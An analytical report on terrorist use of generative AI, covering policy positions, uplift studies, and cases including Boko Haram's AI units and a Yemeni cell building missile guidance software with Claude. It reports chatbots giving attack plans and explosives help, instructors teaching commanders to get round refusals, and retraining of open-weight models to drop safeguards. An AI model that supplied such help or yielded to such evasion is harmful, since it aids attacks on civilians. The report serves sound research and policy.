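# Does AI help terrorists, and what should be done about it? The positions and how they fit together

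## What exactly do people disagree about?

Terrorists use violence, usually against civilians, to frighten a wider public for political, religious or other ideological ends. They can now use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text, make images and answer questions on request, and increasingly carry out whole tasks on their own. Governments, AI companies and scholars of terrorism disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it.

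In mid-2026, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, that the risks of terrorists misusing AI tools are "often overstated". But in November, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that four leading chatbots had given them viable plans for attacks.

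These findings don't quite contradict each other, and a reader can accept both and still not know how worried to be. The investigators showed what a chatbot can produce. They added that the information "wasn't new", and that the chatbots had put together in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. The Coventry scholars asked whether such tools have changed what terrorists actually manage to do.

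### Two questions

Much of the public argument mixes up the factual question of whether AI makes terrorism more likely or more deadly with the policy question of what companies and governments should do about it.

Deciding whether AI helps terrorists does not settle what should be done about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They still want governments to support rigorous testing of what AI can do with chemical and biological agents, because even a small chance of catastrophe is worth guarding against. Someone can also be convinced that AI helps terrorists but oppose restrictions, because they think the restrictions would not reach terrorists or would burden everyone else too much.

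The answer to the factual question also depends on what one measures, and when. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), reviewed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found the overall threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". That judgement covers terrorism as a whole, and most of the reports came out in 2025, so they describe attackers who had weaker AI than is available now. The overall threat could also stay steady while AI helps some attackers, if something else is reducing it.

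### Who the attackers are, and what AI might do for them

The word "terrorists" covers people in very different situations. A lone attacker has nobody to teach him or point out his mistakes. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, for example, opens with the case of a teenager arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that he had used AI in the possible planning. A small cell is a handful of people who trust each other and share the work. Each new member brings skills but also makes it more likely that somebody will reveal the plan. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that AI could ease this trade-off by giving a person something like a human adviser's flexibility while he keeps the secrecy of working alone.

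Insurgent groups, by contrast, fight wars, sometimes hold territory, and have money, weapons and people with combat experience. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgent group from north-eastern Nigeria, has built AI into its fighting and day-to-day operations. Some armed groups also have a state backer, which can supply expertise directly or pass on AI tools.

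Roughly nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98 percent of deaths from terrorism happen in countries in conflict, according to the Global Terrorism Index, an annual count cited by Kempkey and colleagues. The CSIS paper identifies radicalised individuals and small cells as the most persistent threat in the United States. An argument about AI that starts from American plots may therefore have little to do with the places where most victims die.

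The help itself comes in three broad kinds:

- **Propaganda and recruitment.** AI can write, translate and illustrate messages, tailor them to different audiences, and keep up a conversation with a sympathiser. Extremist groups once needed printing presses, translators and media teams for this.
- **Conventional attacks**, meaning attacks with guns, explosives, vehicles, knives or drones. Guns and several types of bomb account for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to the CSIS authors. Here AI can gather information about a target, help with planning and suggest what to do when something goes wrong, although much of the information is already online.
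- **CBRN weapons**, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Few terrorists have tried to make them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons with numerous scientists and engineers among its members, and had only limited success.

The debate over CBRN weapons introduces the idea of tacit knowledge, which later arguments rely on heavily. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as a feel for why a laboratory culture keeps dying. It matters outside laboratories too. Kempkey and colleagues describe reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. If the reports are right, these people went to Ukraine for skills they could not get from a manual. Kempkey and colleagues think conflict zones have so far passed on human skill, not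 knowledge of AI.

An answer for one kind of help might not hold for another, mostly because terrorists face different obstacles in different activities. Propagandists struggle more to get attention than to produce text, so ten times as many posts may not bring in ten times as many recruits. Someone planning a knife attack needs almost no technical knowledge, so AI can add little. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs a great deal, which gives AI more room to help, but they also face more obstacles that advice cannot remove, such as getting materials and equipment.

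Motives also differ. A group that depends on a local population has reason to avoid attacks large enough to harm its own supporters. The CSIS paper identifies cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose, as a greater concern. Such individuals often lack an organisation too, so outside help could make more difference to them than to an established group.

The evidence also differs by type of attack. Conventional plots are common enough that researchers can learn from police and court records how plotters used AI. Attempted biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to rely on experiments and expert judgement. So the claim that AI helps terrorists could be true for translation, partly true for bombs and unknown for pathogens.

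### What AI adds, and who controls it

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine. If a chatbot explains something that the first page of search results explains equally well, the uplift is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how people perform a task with AI and without it, for instance with only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, calls this an uplift study.

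Marginal risk applies the same idea to a model instead of a person. It is the risk that a particular model or release adds to what already exists without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out an early and influential framework in which analysts first describe the existing risk and defences, then assess what an openly released model changes. Bengio and colleagues note that each release may add only a little risk, but these small additions can add up to a lot. The method can miss this because it compares each new model with a world that already contains the previous one.

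Whether anyone can control a model's use depends largely on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter it. With a hosted model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or another provider, and users send requests to it. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights and run the model privately. Open weights are attractive because they let researchers examine the model, people in poorer countries adapt it to their own languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

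Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. They work very differently for hosted and open-weight models. The company behind a hosted model can also do monitoring, which means checking how people use the model so it can block, ban or report dangerous users, and it can fix a weakness for all users at once. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to drop its refusals without the developer seeing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft would put a hosted model in much the same position, except that the thief might have one of the most capable models in existence.

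No combination of these measures stops everything. The risk that remains after the chosen precautions have done their work is the residual risk.

### A formula for the harm

A simple piece of arithmetic helps to keep the different claims apart:

**Expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success, summed over the kinds of attack.**

In symbols, E[H] = Σⱼ Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ, where each j is a kind of attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Kempkey and colleagues use the same three factors for catastrophic terrorism. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it.

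In an invented example, a country sees 20 attempted conventional attacks a year. A quarter of them succeed, and each success kills four people on average, which makes 20 × 0.25 × 4 = 20 deaths a year. Suppose chatbots encourage a few people who would have dropped the idea, help some plotters correct a mistake that would have made the plan fail, and lead others to a more crowded target. Attempts rise to 22, the chance of success to 0.3 and the deaths per success to 4.4, so expected deaths rise to 22 × 0.3 × 4.4, or about 29 a year. Because the factors multiply, expected deaths grow by almost half even though no single factor grows by more than a fifth.

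Adding up the expected deaths from every kind of attack matters just as much. Suppose somebody in the same country attempts a biological attack once in fifty years, and each attempt has a one in twenty chance of succeeding and would kill 10,000 people if it did. That comes to 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. If AI doubled the chance of success, it would add another 10, slightly more than it added through all the conventional attacks together. In most decades, though, there would be no such attack to observe. This is one reason people who study actual plots and people who worry about pandemics often misunderstand each other.

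Nobody has reliable numbers to put in. Anterola and colleagues offer their numbers for cyberattacks as illustrations, and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any. Kempkey and colleagues estimate only the direction of each change. They think AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success, but that greater harm per success is only "a realistic possibility", since the physical obstacles remain. They add that confidence about the direction of a change implies nothing about its size.

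Researchers have studied cyberattacks in more detail. In the risk models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), AI increased the total risk in seven of nine scenarios, through every factor and with none dominant. That result may not carry over to terrorism. AI can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself because the attack takes place on computers, unlike a bombing.

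The factors can also fall. Vaccines reduce the harm per success, and a company that reports a plotter to the police may reduce the chance of success to nothing. How a developer releases a model also affects the estimate. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm due to AI by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can use through a company's servers. The factor is lower when the company restricts access, and it can be higher for open weights.

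### Five positions

Most of what people propose or maintain about AI and terrorism comes down to one of five positions, or to a mixture of them.

| Position | What its supporters hold |
|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Developers should keep the weights of the most capable models away from the public and from thieves. Once a copy is out, nobody can recall it or make its holder keep the safeguards. |
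| Release with monitoring | People should have access to capable models, but through hosted services where the company can see how they use them. The company can then block, ban or report those who look dangerous. |
| Build defences | Some attackers will get capable AI whatever anyone does, so society should make their attacks fail or do less damage. The means include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling medicines, and defensive AI, which is AI that helps to prevent, detect or withstand attacks. |
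| Deny that the threat has changed | Terrorists use AI, but it has not made their attacks much more frequent or more deadly. Lack of skill, materials, organisation and nerve still stops most of them, as it did before. |
| Accept the residual risk | No set of precautions brings the risk to zero, and beyond some point further precautions cost more than they save. Society should then live with what is left. |

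The claim that AI has not changed the threat is the only position about the facts. Securing model weights, monitoring, building defences and accepting the remaining risk are positions about policy. Someone who thinks the threat has not changed therefore still has to say which precautions, if any, are worth keeping. Someone can also want the weights secured without believing that terrorists have gained much from AI so far, if they expect terrorists to gain more from future models.

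## What have terrorists done with AI so far?

Terrorists have asked chatbots about explosives, used them to draft manifestos and, in at least one insurgency, set up special units to consult them. It is harder to tell whether this has made attacks more frequent, more successful or deadlier, because police files and interviews seldom show what the same people would have done without AI.

### Counting the plots

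The clearest count for Western countries comes from ICCT researchers Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, who published it in October 2026. They looked for plots in which people used generative AI operationally, and excluded the many militants and sympathisers who use it only to make or spread propaganda. They identified at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. That figure is a minimum for one region and period, and should not be confused with the twelve cases they analysed in detail.

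Renard and Vlagyimirova also worked on the review of European security services by Lecerf and colleagues, which found the overall threat largely unchanged. In the October analysis, they write that AI is quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activity. Both statements can be true, because terrorists can use AI more without becoming a greater threat.

ICCT's eleven plots are also few compared with all the terrorist plots and attacks in the same countries. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual report on terrorism, lists 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, about half of which failed or were stopped by the authorities. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, counts 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States that year. Even if all eleven plots dated from 2025, they would be about 9 percent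 of the combined 119. This comparison is rough because the three organisations define their cases differently and ICCT also covers Canada.

The true share is probably higher. A plot enters the count only if investigators find the suspect's conversations with a chatbot and somebody then makes them public. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by the Combating Terrorism Center, points out that arrests and prosecutions also reflect what people did months or years earlier. The article cites a tracker of incidents around the world from Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog. The tracker lists more than 30 real plots and attacks in which somebody turned to AI for practical help, and links them to at least 11 tools and over 70 deaths. Nobody knows how many of those people would have lived if the attackers had not used AI.

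Counts like these are even weaker as evidence of a trend. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, described a sharp rise, which may well be real. But chatbot use has also surged in the general population, from which terrorists are drawn. Suppose police uncover 100 plots a year, and plotters use chatbots at about the same rate as everyone else. If that rate rises from 10 to 40 percent, the number of plots involving AI quadruples, even though there are no more plots or deaths than before.

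### Four cases, from Las Vegas to Montreal

On 1 January 2025 a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US special forces soldier, died, and seven people nearby had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The local sheriff called this a "game changer", according to Black Eagle Group (2026), a private intelligence firm. But the attack would probably have happened in much the same form without ChatGPT. A soldier with that background had other ways to learn what he needed, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said at the time that the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet.

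Black Eagle Group lists this case with two others from the first half of 2025 in which US law enforcement records confirm that someone used generative AI while researching, designing or building an explosive device. The firm warns that three cases in five months are too few to show where the threat is heading.

The explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 was far deadlier, killing more than a dozen people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The finding doesn't show that the cell learned anything it could not have found elsewhere, or that the answers shaped the device. Indian investigators' suspects included several doctors, who could read technical material without help. Without a record of what the cell knew before it used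 ChatGPT, we can't tell whether the chatbot made a difference.

Technical help mattered little when a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland, in 2025. He had written his manifesto with ChatGPT, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). In it he said he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, notes that an EU document on the case gives no political motive, so by many definitions the attack was not terrorism. Europol keeps no statistics on this kind of violence, partly because countries define it differently.

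The boy in Pirkkala used a knife and needed no instructions, so if AI made a difference, it did so by affecting whether he attacked. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, analysed the Finnish stabbing, the Las Vegas explosion, the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, California, and other cases. It argues that ordinary conversation with a chatbot can shape a person's grievances, fixations and intentions even when no extremist is steering it. This would raise expected harm by increasing the number of attempts, not their chance of success. This effect is also the hardest to establish from a case file. A chat log can show that someone's language became more violent over several months, but not that the chatbot caused the change, since a diary might have shown the same thing.

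Even less is publicly known about the case of the Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August 2026. Police have not released the details of his alleged use of AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether he asked for a floor plan, encouragement or help with a weapon.

In such cases, someone without a chatbot could use a search engine or look for a human coach. In the mid-2010s, Islamic State operatives coached attackers in Europe over messaging apps, sometimes up to the day of the attack. Someone who would otherwise have looked for such a coach may gain little expertise from a chatbot, but he no longer has to trust a stranger who could be an informant. A chatbot helps more if he would never have found a coach. It is rarely clear from published accounts of plots which situation the suspect was in.

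### Inside Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Boko Haram has split into two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of both, titled *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. The title quotes a former commander.

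HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Repeat interviews let a researcher check whether people's stories hold up, but the evidence still comes from only 27 people. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before anyone would talk.

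Juelich writes in her December 2026 Lawfare article that she interviewed the former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but those dates seem to come from the period the interviews cover. Juelich gives that period as 2023 to about mid-2025 in the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026). So the former members were recalling events from a few months to about three years earlier, and the models they had used were much weaker than today's.

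**How the factions organised their use of AI.** The former members said both factions had created specialist AI units behind the front line. These units put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command and trained commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to Islamic State. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally could not use them and had to send questions through a commander or the AI unit. Juelich told the podcast that this matches the group's rules on phones and the internet, because leaders who rely heavily on coercion do not trust their foot soldiers with either.

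Foreign instructors taught the commanders how to use the chatbots. Former ISWAP members described repeated in-person sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of which brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The instructors supplied laptops, showed commanders how to deal with refusals, and stayed available online afterwards. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts. The role of visiting instructors is perhaps the study's most important finding for forecasting the threat, since they can train other groups too.

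**What they used it for.** The former members described using AI before, during and after missions. The simplest use was identifying captured equipment. Fighters take many of their weapons from the Nigerian army. When they seized something unfamiliar, they used to ask around their network, then wait for online help from Islamic State or for a trainer to arrive. Juelich says commanders now look it up with AI and learn how to maintain it. In this case, according to the interviews, the group would have got its answer without AI, but later and from a person.

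It is less clear how much AI has helped with planning. One former fighter said that the group had sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and that with AI's help it learned that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. Others said they had learned from AI how to get motorcycles across the trenches that the army digs around bases and towns. They also described asking it for tactical adjustments during operations and using it to review failed ones afterwards. AI may have taught them all this, but they could also have learned to use smaller units from their losses, as commanders have often done without AI.

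Former members also said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one commander told Juelich. But interviewees also reported wrong answers and described people dying in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the men had carried them out badly. The interviewees said their shortage of technically skilled people was the main thing holding them back.

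The boldest claim, from Juelich's respondents, is that AI gave ISWAP the specific answers it needed to arm drones, after the group had tried for a long time using the internet and foreign assistance. Armed drones were new to ISWAP, though not to warfare. The respondents may be right that AI got the group past a technical obstacle that its other sources had not, but people tend to credit whatever help came last, and by then ISWAP had years of failed attempts and outside coaching to build on.

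Juelich does not claim that she measured how much AI improved the factions' capabilities, or that AI enabled any attack they could not otherwise have carried out. Interviews could hardly establish either. The people she spoke to had left the group and were willing to talk to a researcher, so they may differ from those who stayed. Because access was restricted, they might have learned some of what they knew about AI second-hand. A former fighter may also have reasons to make his old unit sound clever, or to blame AI for what he did. Interviewees' memories of a chatbot's answers are also less reliable than chat logs.

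Even so, the testimony is much better evidence that Boko Haram organised itself around AI than of what it gained by doing so. Several people could be mistaken about why a bomb was bigger, but members of two rival factions are much less likely to be independently mistaken about having had instructors, laptops and a unit that ran the accounts.

In her December article, Juelich concludes that terrorist groups "have long recognized what these systems can do for them", while the US government is only slowly becoming aware of the risk. She cites the GAO's tests of chatbots alongside the interviews, and the two support each other, since investigators in the United States and fighters in Nigeria both got help that developers meant to withhold. Her claim about terrorist groups in general goes beyond her fieldwork, which covers two factions of one movement, but the visiting instructors make it plausible.

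The former members described only conventional uses. Some said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich says the leadership had apparently discussed biological ones, which seemed out of reach. The leaders disagreed more about releasing such a weapon than about acquiring one.

### Weapons software in Yemen

An AI company can read the conversations on its own service, whereas interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including work on conventional weapons.

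In one case Anthropic identified what it called "a cell of threat actors based in northern Yemen" that was running three weapons programmes. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) quotes the company describing them as a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another missile in several variants. The cell used Claude to develop guidance and control software. It tested a guided rocket, which failed, and Anthropic knows this because the users came back to ask Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon, and it blocked the users' accounts.

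Anthropic did not say who the users were. Journalists suggested that they belonged to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, infers this from their location, which is sensible but does not identify them. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told her it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the Houthis would develop weapons from open sources when they had advanced production capabilities of their own, though he would presumably have said this even if the users were Houthis.

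Who they were matters for judging how much Claude helped, as well as for assigning blame. According to an account of Anthropic's report in Naharnet, software of this kind would otherwise have required a team of engineers. For a handful of enthusiasts without such a team, that would be very large uplift. The Houthis already had missiles, drones and a state backer, so Claude might have saved their engineers some time or let a side project go ahead without them. The chat logs are consistent with either possibility. Whoever they were, the help had not produced a usable weapon by the time Anthropic stepped in, and nobody can say whether the next test would have worked.

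The Yemeni cell is also not a representative sample of what violent groups do with Claude. In a statement carried by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. And a company sees only what its own customers do. Boko Haram's units spread their work over several providers, so each provider would have seen only part of it.

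### Propaganda

Researchers noticed propaganda first, partly because they can observe it remotely. Supporters of jihadist groups use AI to translate material and to put synthetic presenters in videos, and far-right networks use it to produce and spread content. According to Juelich, unofficial media outlets and online sympathisers adopted AI well before most of the groups themselves. Some sympathisers objected that AI trained on Western voices and faces was un-Islamic.

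Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University who spoke on the same podcast, compares two groups to show why some need AI more than others. Al-Shabaab, the jihadist insurgency in Somalia, already had an effective media operation in Somali, Swahili, Arabic and English, so it had little reason to change it. Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan wants to reach new audiences, and uses AI more often to produce material in languages it did not cover before. Without AI, it would have needed more translators or had to publish in fewer languages.

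AI has probably increased the amount of propaganda and the number of languages it appears in. It is much harder to tell whether it has produced more recruits, because people who join a violent group have usually seen a lot of material and seldom know which of it persuaded them. Juelich thinks propaganda gets too much attention compared with uses on the battlefield, which leave no trace online.

### Do groups that use AI become more dangerous?

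Single cases are limited evidence, so another approach is to look at how a group's attacks changed after it adopted AI. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, from the think tank behind the Global Terrorism Index, puts ISWAP's attacks at 20 in 2024 and 92 in 2025.

The evidence is too weak to credit AI with that rise. The former members say they began using AI in 2023, so if it caused the rise, it did so after a delay. That is possible, because training takes time to spread and a group may gain little until it solves a particular problem, such as arming drones. But ISWAP was also receiving other kinds of foreign help. Juelich says armed groups share knowledge of AI through the same contacts they have long used to teach each other about weapons, drones and tactics. So a group that receives AI instructors is probably receiving other instructors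 too, and we cannot separate their effects using attack figures. Juelich herself says that when a group grows stronger, there are too many other variables to say clearly that AI was the reason.

Al-Shabaab seems to be behind Boko Haram in using AI, but Bacon reports that it has been building a drone capability, with some members who were trained by the Houthis in Yemen now training others. So an armed group can develop a drone capability through human teachers, and ISWAP might have managed it that way without AI, perhaps later.

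The comparison is also flawed. American air strikes have made al-Shabaab wary of phones and the internet, and Bacon thinks this also discourages it from using AI. The strikes presumably limit its attacks as well. If researchers found that groups without AI attacked less, the cause might be air strikes rather than the lack of AI.

Attack figures can also miss gains from AI. Some of Juelich's interviewees said that AI had helped them lose fewer of their own men. Fewer losses would leave a group stronger the following year without raising this year's attack count.

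Bacon's impression is that AI improves some activities of some groups by 5 or 10 percent, perhaps 20. This is a specialist's informal estimate, not a measurement. Controlled experiments can better isolate what AI adds, though they study volunteers and test questions instead of terrorists. Bacon limits her estimate to established organisations, which had their own ways of building bombs and planning raids before chatbots existed. She wonders whether a group that forms now and builds its methods around AI from the start would develop faster, and says nobody can answer that yet.

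## How much does AI add to what an attacker could do without it?

Experiments can isolate what AI adds better than case files and interviews can, because the researchers decide who gets AI. The largest laboratory trial found no clear gain for beginners using mid-2025 models, while a study of computer-based problems found a large gain with models from about the same time. Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons depends on how to interpret these two results together.

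### How an uplift experiment works

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people with similar backgrounds to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI, then give both groups the same tasks. Random assignment tends to spread talent and determination evenly between the groups, so if one group does better by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely reason. In the more careful trials, the judges do not know which group produced the results.

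Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that demand some of the same skills. The results cannot settle whether someone could make a weapon. A person who completes the harmless task may still be unable to make one, and a person who fails might have succeeded with an easier method or another year of practice.

Most of the trials concern biology. One reason, given by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, is that skill is one of the main barriers to biological work, which uses common equipment and materials. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons, by contrast, by controlling fissile material. The trials also focus on biology because an attack could kill so many people that even a small change in its chance of success matters.

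### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The nonprofit research group Active Site ran the largest public trial from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools.

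Participants had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course in using AI, but nobody taught them the science or told them which materials to pick. Each person worked alone on five tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease and kept the tasks separate so that their products did not combine into anything dangerous.

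The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three.

Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79. At face value, people with AI succeeded about a fifth less often. But only nine people succeeded across both groups. If two more in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, which would have suggested that AI helped.

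Nine successes are too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The 95 percent interval around the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent, those limits would mean that AI cut the rate to about 1.6 percent or raised it to about 17 percent. When Hong and colleagues report "no significant difference", they mean that the trial could not tell a large fall from a large rise, not that it showed the two groups to be equal.

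That interval is very wide for policy purposes. Suppose a country expects ten deaths a year from biological attacks, and that the ratio applied to a whole attack instead of three laboratory tasks. AI would prevent nearly eight of those deaths at the bottom of the interval and add about 16 at the top.

The team had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

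Results for the single tasks rest on more successes. A ratio above 1 means that the AI group did better.

| Task | Success rate with AI divided by rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
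| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant. That is suggestive, but excluding people who attended less weakens random assignment's protection against bias, and a trial that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance.

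People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step than of the group without AI. Someone who gets further before getting stuck might succeed with more time, and a determined attacker could have that time.

Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86 percent probability that it helps at all. For the three core tasks the estimate was 1.32, even though the raw result was below 1, because the model uses the better results on some tasks to inform its estimates for others. This is reasonable if AI helps in similar ways across tasks, but less so if it helps people grow cells and misleads them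 about DNA. The team also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The pooled figure is still the best single summary of the trial. It suggests a modest benefit, though AI may not help at all and is unlikely to multiply the chance of success by more than about two and a half.

### A smaller pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues had run a similar but much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

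On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Chemical tests then confirmed the right product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. One person more or less in either group would change the comparison. Experts also gave hints when people got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

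Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift, but place more weight on their observations of participants. In an early version of the experiment, a ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The researchers argue that because people and circumstances vary too much, studies like this should describe how AI helps or misleads people instead of aiming for statistical significance. Close observation helps explain a result, but a study without enough participants can't establish how large the benefit is. Governments and companies need at least a rough estimate of that to decide how much a precaution is worth.

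### Larger gains on a computer

The results are very different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI companies, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Participants answered hard questions and wrote code for problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several models of roughly the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

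AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, making them about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and others have repeated the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so their ratio is higher here than the ratio of the accuracies. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

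Beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, beginners with AI scored about 28 percent, experts 22 percent and beginners without AI 5 percent. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so AI had made the beginners better at answering that kind of question but not better virologists than the experts.

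Two results help show where the benefit came from. On many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than when beginners used them. AI made no clear difference on one test designed by virologists, in which both groups had received the scientific paper containing most of what they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants to read the information rather than search for it. If so, much of what AI adds is finding the right information and judging what matters. But some participants on that test received incomplete instructions, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

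### What could explain the difference?

The most familiar explanation is tacit knowledge. Unlike a question on a screen, which needs one right answer, a laboratory procedure can fail at any step, even when the instructions are perfect. On this view, AI solves only the part of the problem that can be put into words, and the attacker still needs hands-on skill.

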